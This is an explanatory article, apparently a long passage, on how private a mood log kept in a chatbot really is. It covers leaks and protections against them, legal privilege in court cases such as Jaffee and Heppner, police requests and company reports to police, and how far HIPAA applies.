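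In the autumn of 2020 a blackmailer demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from Vastaamo. The company resisted, and he published the notes of at least 300 patients, including politicians and police officers. He then emailed roughly 30,000 patients and demanded €200 from each, or €500 if they didn't pay within 24 hours. If they had all paid €200, he would have collected €6 million, about 13 times what he had demanded from the company. Prosecutors later charged more than 21,000 counts of attempted extortion and only 20 of completed extortion, so it seems very few people paid.

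The consequences are still unfolding six years later:

- Vastaamo went bankrupt in February 2021. That December the Finnish data protection authority fined it €608,000 for breaking the GDPR, which works out at less than €20 per patient.
- A court convicted the hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, in April 2024 and sentenced him to six years and three months. An appeal court released him in September 2025 because of the time he had already spent in detention. In July 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, so his prison sentence stands, but by then he was a wanted man, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026).
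- The former chief executive received a suspended sentence in 2023 for a data protection crime. An appeal court acquitted him in December 2025.
- Victims can receive between €1,000 and €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their notes were, according to Piiroinen (2026), in *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*. More than 22,600 people turned to a victim support charity.

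Kivimäki had everything he needed in one place: each person's secret, name and contact details. The Chat & Ask AI database had complete chat histories, but 404 Media's list of its contents doesn't mention names or email addresses. Someone who broke into Ruth's account would get both her chat log and her email address.

Ruth's entries are less revealing than a therapist's notes, but blackmail has become easier since 2020. A language model could now find the most damaging passages in tens of thousands of files in hours, a task that used to take a person months.

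### Which protections stop which leaks

Ordinary encryption, which companies often cite in response to worries about leaks, would not have prevented any of the chatbot leaks above. Other protections would have stopped some of them.

| Cause of the leak | A second login step | Saved chats that only the user can unlock | A model on the user's own device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open database | No | Yes | Yes |
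| Shared link in search results | No | No | Yes, because there is no link |
| Public feed | No | No | Yes, because there is no feed |
| Breached supplier | No | Yes for chats, no for email addresses | Yes |
| Stolen password | Usually | Depends on whether the password also unlocks the chats | Yes, because there is no online account |
| Borrowed, unlocked phone | No | No | No |
| Hidden instructions | No | No | Only if the model can't reach the internet |

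### Why ordinary encryption leaves the company able to read

Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. The large chatbot companies use it in two places.

Encryption in transit protects a message on its way to the server. Ruth's phone and OpenAI's server agree on a key, and the phone scrambles her entry before sending it. Whoever runs the café's wifi can see that she is using ChatGPT but can't read what she types. The server unscrambles the entry because the model needs the actual words to write a reply. Cryptographers have methods for computing on scrambled data, but these slow a large model down so much that no major chatbot uses them.

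Encryption at rest scrambles the saved copy of a conversation, so a thief who stole a disk from the data centre couldn't read it. But the company holds the key, and its software uses it whenever a user scrolls through their history or a reviewer opens a chat. An open database also unscrambles the records for anyone it accepts as a legitimate user.

Encrypted chatbot traffic can still reveal the topic of a conversation, because chatbots send replies in small pieces whose size and timing vary with the words. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers tested software that looked for these patterns in the traffic of 28 models. For many of the models, it identified 5% to 20% of the conversations on a chosen topic with no false alarms, even when other conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one. Several companies, including OpenAI, then added random padding to hide the sizes of the pieces. Without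 that padding, an employer could in principle have searched its network traffic for conversations about depression.

### Locking the company out

In a messaging app such as Signal, end-to-end encryption means that only the people in the conversation have the keys. A chatbot conversation is between a person and a model on a company's server, so applying the term to it requires deciding what counts as the second end.

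Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in July 2025. Lumo encrypts saved chats with keys that only the user can unlock, so a leaked database would contain nothing readable. Each message is still readable on Proton's servers while the model answers it. Proton promises not to keep a log, but users can't check that. Lumo runs openly available models, which may do worse on hard questions than the best ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. A user who loses her password and recovery details may also lose her chat history.

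Secure hardware also protects the message while the model is answering it. The model runs in a sealed part of the server called a trusted execution environment, which the chip is designed to close even to the server's administrators. Before sending the message, the phone requests a signed statement of exactly which software is running inside. If that software is on a list of approved versions, the phone encrypts the message so that only a key held in the sealed area can decrypt it.

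Several companies offered this by 2026, mostly for particular features:

- Apple uses its Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that are too demanding for the phone itself, and lets outside researchers inspect the software.
- Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 for some features on its Pixel phones.
- Meta's Incognito Chat uses a sealed environment on Meta's servers.
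- Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, uses sealed hardware for whole conversations.

Ordinary chats in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't work this way, since all three companies use human reviewers. If the companies switched, they couldn't train on the conversations, and their staff couldn't check chats that software had flagged as involving fraud or someone in danger. Users would also lose some convenience, because a service that keeps nothing can't remember what they said about their sleep last month.

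Tests suggest that sealed environments protect data well but not perfectly. In October 2025 a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described a device, built for under $1,000, that reads data as it moves between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed environments. The method requires physical access to the server, so a remote hacker couldn't use it, but a dishonest data-centre operator might. The team didn't test Apple's system, which uses Apple's own chips.

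### Running the model at home

If the model runs on Ruth's own laptop, her log never has to leave it. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio download a model and can then run it without an internet connection. Then only people who can use the laptop, and any cloud service that backs it up, can read the text.

Running a model on her own device would mean worse answers and more effort. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a model running on one top-of-the-range gaming graphics card could match the best models from six to twelve months earlier. An ordinary laptop or phone can only run smaller models, which make more mistakes. Nothing syncs between devices, and if her laptop breaks she loses the log unless she has a backup. A small model is probably good enough for comparing sleep with mood, though a spreadsheet would do the arithmetic more reliably. A small model is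 a poorer choice for questions about medication.

Home set-ups can leak too. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted about 175,000 computers running Ollama that strangers could reach over the internet. Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on unless someone changes the setting, so Ruth would avoid this exposure if she left that setting alone.

### Taking the names out before sending

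Software can also remove identifying details on the user's device before a message is sent. If Ruth typed "Dr Malik put me on 100 mg", the program would send "[PERSON 1] put me on 100 mg" and put the name back when the reply arrived. Microsoft's Presidio, a free toolkit for developers, detects such details, and some browser extensions do the same for chatbot users. None of the big chatbots automatically removes them on the user's device.

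The company still sees the rest of the text and knows whose account it came from. Masking doesn't prevent leaks, though it can make any leak less harmful. It also protects less than it appears to, since Wen and Li found that AI agents could usually still identify people whose interviews had been masked this way.

A stronger version uses a small model on the user's device to rewrite the whole question without the private details, then sends only the rewritten question to a powerful model. Li Siyan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a system called PAPILLON, which kept the quality of the replies high for 85.5% of questions and let through 7.5% of the personal details. That is a good result for a request to polish a cover letter, but the method would help less with a mood log, because the private details, such as the dose and the sleepless nights, are what the question is about.

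### What Ruth can do today

These steps are ordered roughly by how many kinds of leak each one guards against and how much of the log it protects.

1. **Keep the running log outside the chatbot**, and paste only the relevant week into a temporary chat when she has a question. A leak at the company could then expose a few weeks at most, instead of everything she has written.
2. **Delete the old entries**, along with the memories and files made from them. Thieves can't take what the company no longer has.
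3. **Use the company's own app.** She should check the developer's name in the app store, because a wrapper with a similar logo adds another database and another set of rules.
4. **Lock the account and the phone.** She needs a password she uses nowhere else, multi-factor authentication and a screen lock. ChatGPT now also has a control for tracking sign-ins, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, which could reveal a login that wasn't hers. If she lives with someone she is afraid of, this step comes first.
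5. **Disconnect email and other apps** that the assistant doesn't need. If she needs them, she can turn on Lockdown Mode, under Security in the settings, and turn it off for a single chat when it gets in the way. It doesn't affect training, memory or sharing.
6. **Avoid the share button for anything personal.** She can copy the useful paragraph into a message to her friend instead. She should also look through the links she has already shared and delete them, although that won't remove copies that other people or archives have made.
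7. **Leave out names**, including those of her employer, her clinic and her boss. It costs her nothing, but her manager would still recognise the deadlines.

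## When can courts, police or parents see a conversation?

An opponent in a lawsuit can demand Ruth's log, police can obtain a warrant for it, and OpenAI can decide to alert someone. If Ruth told a therapist the same things, American law would let her keep much of what she said out of court, but that protection does not extend to a chatbot.

### What a therapist can refuse to hand over

In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed a man while responding to a report of a fight. His family sued her in federal court and learned that she had attended about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker after the shooting. The family asked for the notes, but Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over. The judge told the jurors they could assume the notes would have hurt her case, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

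An appeal court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It held that federal courts cannot force a licensed psychotherapist or her patient to disclose what they said in confidence during diagnosis or treatment. Lawyers call this right to withhold relevant evidence a privilege. The court reasoned that therapy depends on patients speaking freely, and that courts would lose little evidence because patients would be unlikely to say damaging things without a privilege. It also refused to let judges decide case by case, since a patient needs to know in advance whether her words will stay confidential.

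The privilege has several limits:

- It covers what the patient told the therapist, but not the underlying facts. Redmond still had to answer questions about the shooting.
- A patient can lose it by making her mental health part of a lawsuit. If Ruth sued her employer for causing her depression, the court might well open her therapist's notes.
- State courts, which hear most divorces and custody disputes, apply their own state's privilege. Every state has one, with its own exceptions, such as for child abuse.
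- The Supreme Court added in a footnote that the privilege must give way when only the therapist's disclosure can avert a serious threat of harm.

### Why a chatbot is different

A general-purpose assistant is not licensed and does not treat patients, so the rule in *Jaffee*, as worded, does not cover Ruth's log. The best-known ruling on privilege for chatbot conversations concerns lawyers, but much of its reasoning would also apply to therapists.

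Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he learned that he was under investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, and Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim. Rakoff, the trial judge, gave three reasons:

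1. Claude is not a lawyer.
2. The conversations were not confidential, because Heppner had accepted a privacy policy that let Anthropic collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
3. Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice. His lawyers had not told him to use it, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude tells users that it can't give any. Rakoff thought this point was closer, since Heppner said he meant to discuss the results with his lawyers.

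The first two reasons readily apply to Ruth, since ChatGPT is not a therapist and she too accepted a privacy policy. Rakoff also wrote that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him when he typed it into Claude. A court that followed this reasoning could decide that Ruth gave up her privilege in an email from her therapist when she pasted it into ChatGPT to ask what it meant.

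But Rakoff suggested the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because the chatbot might then have counted as their agent. By analogy, Ruth would have a better argument if her therapist asked her to keep the log in a tool the clinic supplied.

Rakoff's second reason is the easiest to attack. Therapists and patients also exchange emails through companies whose terms allow some disclosures, and courts don't usually treat those emails as public. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. They give the example of a defendant who uses an AI translator. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI functions as an interlocutor* agrees with Rakoff.

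Other courts don't have to follow one trial judge's ruling. In the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected material that a woman representing herself had prepared with ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the two rulings. The Michigan protection was for "work product", which is material that people prepare for litigation. It would not help Ruth, because she writes her log to keep track of her moods.

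### Should there be an "AI privilege"?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began calling for something like an "AI privilege" in June 2025. On a podcast the next month, he said that people tell ChatGPT their most personal troubles and that a court could make OpenAI hand over those conversations. He said those conversations deserve the same protection as talks with a therapist.

The better arguments for his proposal come from *Jaffee*. The Supreme Court included social workers in the privilege partly because their clients often can't afford a psychiatrist. Nearly half of the chatbot users whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed couldn't easily get professional help either. It seems unfair for the law to protect the confidences of people who can pay for a therapist but not those of people who can't.

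But the court's other argument is weaker for chatbots. The court expected patients to stay silent without a privilege, so courts would gain no evidence by refusing one. Millions of people already confide in chatbots without a privilege, and their conversations are evidence that would not otherwise exist. Some of them wrongly believe that the law protects what they say, so people may confide less as more of them learn that it doesn't.

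Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff quotes, argues that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Jaffee*, argued that a confidence can be valuable without being privileged. He thought most people would miss their mother's advice more than a psychotherapist's, yet the law has no privilege for talking to one's mother.

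A privilege would also be hard to define for a product that people use for everything. A therapist's whole session is treatment, but Ruth's mood entry may sit between a spreadsheet formula and a recipe. A broad privilege could also help OpenAI withhold evidence in cases about its own conduct. When Altman first raised the idea, the company was fighting a court order that required it to keep users' deleted chats.

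A narrower law could avoid some of these problems by letting users, but not companies, claim the privilege, and by covering only services that don't train on the conversations or show them to reviewers. The protected chats would then be much more like a therapist's notes, though ordinary ChatGPT accounts wouldn't qualify today.

### How a newspaper's lawsuit stopped people's chats from being deleted

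The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied the newspaper's articles to train its models. The Times wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its journalism, and users' conversations were the obvious evidence.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep chat output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who used OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise or Edu plans, or business customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, let it stand.

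Someone who deleted a mood log on 1 July 2025 would have expected OpenAI to erase it by the end of that month. Instead, because of a lawsuit in which the user had no part, the company moved it to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company said it was still storing some user data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. It said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but gave no date for deleting the data it still held.

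Meanwhile the newspaper and the other plaintiffs were seeking a different set of chats, and first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024, then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant results. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Rakoff later cited Stein's order to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they voluntarily gave to a company.

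Wang relied on several safeguards. OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing over the logs, a protective order restricted who could see them and what they could do with them, and the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held. These are serious protections, and the lawyers were looking for copied articles rather than secrets.

Still, the sample must contain a lot of personal material. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, and if the same were true of ChatGPT, 20 million conversations would include about 580,000 affective ones. Removing names wouldn't disguise all the users, as the studies of anonymised interviews found. Ruth started her log in September 2026, so neither set of data includes it, but a court in another case could make a similar order.

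### When the other side in a lawsuit wants the log

Ruth is more likely to face a demand from someone she knows. In a custody dispute, her former partner might want to show that she was unwell. If she brought a claim against her employer, the company might argue that her sleepless nights began before the new manager arrived.

The opponent would usually ask Ruth herself for the log during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant evidence. She can object that the log is irrelevant or that the request is too broad, and she can ask the judge to restrict who sees it. But she can't refuse on the ground that talking to a chatbot is like talking to a therapist.

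Her opponent could also send a subpoena to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil requests that come through a California court, promises to notify the user beforehand where it legally can, and warns that it may object if the opponent hasn't first tried to get the data from her. The Stored Communications Act, an old federal law, generally stops email and storage companies from giving private litigants the contents of messages, but courts haven't settled how it applies to chatbots.

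Deleting the log is a good idea until a lawsuit is likely. After that, destroying relevant evidence can lead to a penalty, so Ruth should ask a lawyer before deleting it.

### What police need

Police need more legal authority to get the text of a conversation than to find out who owns an account. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) sets these requirements for American authorities:

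| What they want | What they need |
|---|---|
| Account details, such as name, email address and payment information | A subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent |
| The text of chats and uploaded files | A search warrant or equivalent |
| Either, in an emergency | A written explanation of the danger, and of why there is no time for the usual process |

A prosecutor can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. For a warrant, police have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. While they get the paperwork, they can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. If Ruth deleted her chat during that period, OpenAI would presumably keep the preserved copy.

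OpenAI tells users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids telling them or doing so could put someone in danger. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with OpenAI Ireland, which requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law. Police outside Ireland usually have to go through their governments.

In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a warrant if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It can refuse emergency requests, and it met only one of the ten it received in the second half of 2025.

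The numbers are small but growing quickly. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which doesn't give the number of requests the company met.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for chat text | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43 met) | 13 (10 met) | 1 (1 met) |
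| July–December 2025 | 224 (146 met) | 75 (62 met) | 10 (1 met) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over chat text from 84 of its hundreds of millions of accounts. It also received between 0 and 249 national security requests, which the US government lets companies report only as a range. In the same six months, Anthropic received two requests for chat text and met both. Snap, which runs Snapchat, received 15,104 search warrants in the United States alone, about 200 times the number of requests for chat text that OpenAI received worldwide.

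These counts leave out conversations that police find themselves. The FBI got Heppner's Claude documents by searching his home, without asking Anthropic. Police could likewise read Ruth's whole log on an unlocked phone or a laptop with the chat history open, although they would generally need a warrant to search the device.

### When the company raises the alarm

OpenAI also contacts people without anyone asking. In each case software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it before the company decides.

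| Who hears | Whose conversations | What sets it off | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent | Teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's | Signs of serious self-harm, or a ban for conversations about violence | A short alert, without the chats |
| A "trusted contact" | Adults who have nominated one | Talk of self-harm that raises a serious safety concern | The general reason, without the chats |
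| Police | Any user | A credible and imminent risk of harm to others | The user's messages, in the known cases |

Parents have received ChatGPT alerts about self-harm since September 2025 and about bans for violence since July 2026, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The alerts are on by default once the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. Either of them can end the link, and the parent gets a message if the teenager does, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it would sometimes raise false alarms but preferred that to staying silent. It was also working out when to call the emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent.

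Most parents would want such an alert. But some teenagers are distressed because of a parent, and an alert that mentions self-harm could make things worse at home. They can avoid this by not linking their account to the parent's, but then no alert is sent even when one might help.

The adult version leaves more to the user. Ruth could nominate her sister, who would have a week to accept. If the software detected a serious concern, ChatGPT would tell Ruth that it might notify her sister and suggest ways to raise the concern with her sister herself. Reviewers would then read the exchange. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Ruth can remove her sister at any time. She would lose little privacy by naming her sister, because she chooses the person in advance and the software checks her chats anyway.

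Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT steers people who want to hurt themselves towards help, but that OpenAI's reviewers can report someone who seems about to hurt others. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for reporting, after a case in which it did not call the police.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account for breaking its rules on violence but decided that the threat wasn't imminent enough to report. Canadian police say the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company would report the account under its newer criteria. She added that the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI found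 only after police released the name. Altman later apologised to the town, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that, under the current criteria, a user doesn't have to mention all three of a target, a method and a time before the company reports them. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to police between July and September 2026. Anthropic also reports users to police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two reports in six weeks and complains that the company has published no threshold for making them.

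### Two arrests

A 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT about a break-up, then described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI. Police found that he had also been sending her threatening messages, and arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The file that police received contained two months of his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's report looks justified here, because the woman was in danger and the threatening messages confirmed it.

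In a second, less clear case, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer spent nearly two months telling ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI reported him, and the report reached the Brazilian police through the FBI. They arrested him in June 2026 and found a rope with a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting. An officer said everything in the report had proved true, but the farmer's lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged when he was released.

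The lawyer also complains that investigators received only his client's side of the conversation (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Experts quoted in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) raise the same problem. A chatbot can encourage a fantasy, or suggest a role-play that the user then joins, and nobody can tell from the user's messages alone whether it did. OpenAI could fix this by sending the chatbot's replies as well.

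### How this compares with a therapist's duty to warn

Therapists sometimes have to break a confidence too. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. Two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the state's Supreme Court decided that a therapist who believes a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality. Many American states now impose some version of this duty, while others only permit therapists to warn.

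Reviewers at a chatbot company make a similar judgement with much less information. If Ruth said "he moved my deadline again, I could kill him" to a therapist who had known her for a year, the therapist could ask what she meant and watch her face. A reviewer who saw the same words in a chat could read her earlier messages but couldn't ask her anything. A therapist can also lose her licence for a serious misjudgement, while a reviewer's mistakes are hard for anyone outside the company to find. American law lets a company report an emergency, but generally doesn't require a report or set the standard for making one.

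There is some evidence that even a therapist's duty to warn can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in 2014 and estimated that making the duty mandatory had raised homicides by about 5%. Possible explanations are that dangerous patients stop confiding or that therapists avoid treating them. The estimate is far from certain because the states differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always means fewer deaths. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), another Chinese account of the Florida case, argues that people who fear surveillance may likewise hide from chatbots the thoughts that would have revealed a risk.

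Chatbot users may be harder to deter. Most of Kwesi's participants kept using chatbots even though they feared that outsiders could see their logs. But she interviewed them before reports to the police became news, and her study didn't include people who had stopped confiding in chatbots.

It is also hard to measure how much the reports improve safety. OpenAI says they help to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that the company's announcement doesn't give the number that led to arrests or charges, or compare the total with earlier quarters. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could fill some of these gaps if the company includes the failures.

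On the present evidence, reporting a credible threat to kill someone seems right, as long as the threshold stays high. Reporting adults' suicidal thoughts to the police would be much harder to defend. OpenAI estimates that more than a million of its users show signs of severe distress, compared with about 200 police reports a quarter. Even a small error rate would therefore send officers to the homes of thousands of people who needed someone to talk to, and many others would probably stop disclosing such thoughts. Alerting a person the user has chosen avoids most of these problems, although it can't help someone who has nobody to choose.

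## Does HIPAA protect a mood log in a chatbot?

HIPAA normally doesn't protect a mood log in a consumer chatbot account. Whether the law applies depends on who holds the information, not how sensitive it is. It covers a dentist's reminder that Ruth is due for a cleaning, but not the three months of notes on her mood and medication that she keeps in ChatGPT. If she typed the same notes into a tool her clinic supplied, HIPAA would usually apply.

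### Who has to comply

The definitions are in eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. They lead to three questions, in this order:

1. Is the holder a covered entity? That means a health plan, a clearinghouse (a company that converts billing data from one format to another) or a health provider that sends information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims.
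2. If not, is it a business associate? That is a company that handles protected health information on behalf of a covered entity. Its subcontractors count too.
3. Does it hold identifiable health information in that role? The information must concern someone's health, care or payment for care, and must identify the person or give a reasonable basis for doing so. Data that passes HIPAA's de-identification test falls outside the law.

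An organisation that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules", according to *Covered Entities*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rules.

HIPAA covers a health care provider only if it carries out certain transactions electronically, such as billing insurers, and OpenAI doesn't bill an insurer for a user's chats. Someone could argue that ChatGPT provides health care when a user describes her mood, because the regulation's definition of care includes counselling about a person's mental condition, but that alone wouldn't make OpenAI a covered entity. The electronic transaction requirement exists because Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 partly to standardise electronic insurance paperwork. A human therapist who takes only cash and never files an electronic claim may also fall outside HIPAA,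 although state confidentiality law and the licensing board still apply to her.

OpenAI isn't a business associate in this case either, because it provides the service to Ruth, not on behalf of her clinic. The law firm Rivkin Radler reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT Health in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*.

### The same log in five places

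| Where the entries are | Who HIPAA binds | What Ruth can demand under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Her own ChatGPT account | Nobody | Nothing |
| ChatGPT's Health feature, connected to her hospital records | The hospital, for its own copy | A copy or correction of the hospital's record, and nothing from OpenAI |
| Her clinic's assistant, under a business associate agreement | The clinic and the companies that run the tool for it | A copy, corrections, and notice of a breach |
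| Her therapist's personal ChatGPT account | The therapist, if she bills electronically | Notice of a breach, and a list of improper disclosures |
| An app that her health plan supplies | The plan and the app's developer | The same as from the clinic |

Ruth can still use OpenAI's controls to export or delete the chats in her own account, and some state laws may give her more rights. Turning off training on her chats doesn't bring the account under HIPAA.

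Once Ruth connects her hospital to OpenAI's Health feature, the same diagnosis is stored in two places under different rules. If a hospital clerk looked it up out of curiosity, the hospital would have a HIPAA problem, but if someone at OpenAI did the same, the company's own rules and other laws would apply.

If Ruth disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but not the details already in her chats, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. When the feature opened to more users in July 2026, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which by default allows "low-risk actions", so ChatGPT may no longer ask Ruth each time.

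**The clinic's assistant.** Ruth sends her requests to the clinic, which generally has 30 days to give her a copy of her records and can take another 30 if it explains the delay. Her right of access covers her medical and billing records and anything else the clinic uses to make decisions about her. If the assistant summarised a month of entries for her psychiatrist and then discarded them, she might be able to get only the summary. HIPAA lets her ask for corrections but gives her no right to have the log deleted, and state laws often require clinics to keep medical records for years.

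Suppose Ruth's therapist pastes her session notes into an ordinary ChatGPT account to get a summary. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher interviewed in USC Price School's *Why doctors using ChatGPT are unknowingly violating HIPAA*, calls this "technically, a data breach", because the notes are on OpenAI's servers without the protections HIPAA requires. The therapist would have to notify Ruth unless a documented risk assessment showed a low probability that the information had been compromised. Properly de-identifying the notes before pasting them would avoid the problem.

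OpenAI might become a business associate in this case without knowing it, because the definition depends on what a company does for a covered entity, whether or not it has signed anything. Under HHS guidance on cloud services, such a company has a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of finding out.

The summary could also be wrong. In *AI and HIPAA*, the law professor Stacey Tovino gives the example of a physician whose inaccurate ChatGPT summary goes into a patient's record and is then used in her treatment and billing. If ChatGPT changed Ruth's 100 mg to 200 mg, she could ask her therapist to correct the record. The therapist would normally have 60 days to respond and could refuse if she believed the record was accurate. Ruth could then add a statement of disagreement.

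A company that offers a personal health record on behalf of a covered entity, such as a health plan, is a business associate, so HIPAA applies to both the plan and the company. HIPAA may not cover an app that the plan only recommends or offers at a discount. Ruth can check for a HIPAA notice from her plan that covers the app, since the plan's logo on the download page doesn't show that HIPAA applies.

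The plan might also be her employer's. HIPAA treats a company health plan as separate from the company and restricts what the plan can share with it. The employer can't use that information to decide whether to promote or dismiss her, though she would still be safer leaving complaints about her manager out of that app. The rules exempt a plan with fewer than 50 participants that the employer runs itself. And if the employer offers a wellness app directly, outside its health plan, HIPAA ordinarily doesn't cover what she types there.

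### How records leave HIPAA when a patient sends them to an app

HIPAA gives patients a right to obtain their records. A patient can give her copy to a relative, post it online or load it into an app, and HIPAA's protections don't carry over to that copy. She also has the right to have electronic records sent straight to an app, as Ruth does when she connects her hospital to ChatGPT.

Once an app receives records at the patient's direction, HIPAA no longer protects that copy unless the app's developer is a covered entity or business associate, as HHS's *FAQs* (2019) explain. National Law Review's *OCR Issues Five New HIPAA FAQs* notes that a provider generally has to send the records even if it doubts the app's security or worries about what the developer will do with them. The provider can warn the patient, but it isn't liable for the app's later conduct.

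A hospital remains responsible if the app operates on its behalf. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS guidance clarifies HIPAA liability with use of 3rd-party health apps* quotes an HHS example in which a patient chooses an app that her provider already uses to serve patients. The provider may then be liable if the app wrongly discloses her records.

HHS now says its guidance, *The access right, health apps, & APIs*, applies only as far as it is consistent with a 2020 court ruling, *Ciox Health v. Azar*. The ruling limited the right to have records sent to third parties to electronic copies of electronic health records. Most hospital connections to a chatbot send copies of that kind, so the ruling makes little difference to Ruth.

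Without the rule, hospitals could withhold records whenever they disapproved of the recipient, and some would use privacy as an excuse to keep patients from changing doctors or getting a second opinion. But the rule works best when patients understand what they are giving up, and a hospital portal's sign-in screen is a poor place to learn that. If Ruth wants help understanding one blood test, she may not need to connect her records. She could type in just that result.

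Chatbots typically fall outside HIPAA, as Harvard law professor Cohen explains in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026). In *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*, Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026) discuss the possible benefits of giving complete records to a language model, and the risks of privacy violations, discrimination and wider health disparities.

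### ChatGPT Health and ChatGPT for Healthcare

OpenAI sells consumer and professional health products with nearly the same name. It states that the consumer product, ChatGPT Health (now called Health in ChatGPT), isn't intended for clinical use and comes without a business associate agreement. OpenAI says that ChatGPT for Healthcare, which is for hospitals and other organisations, and the separate ChatGPT for Clinicians both support HIPAA compliance.

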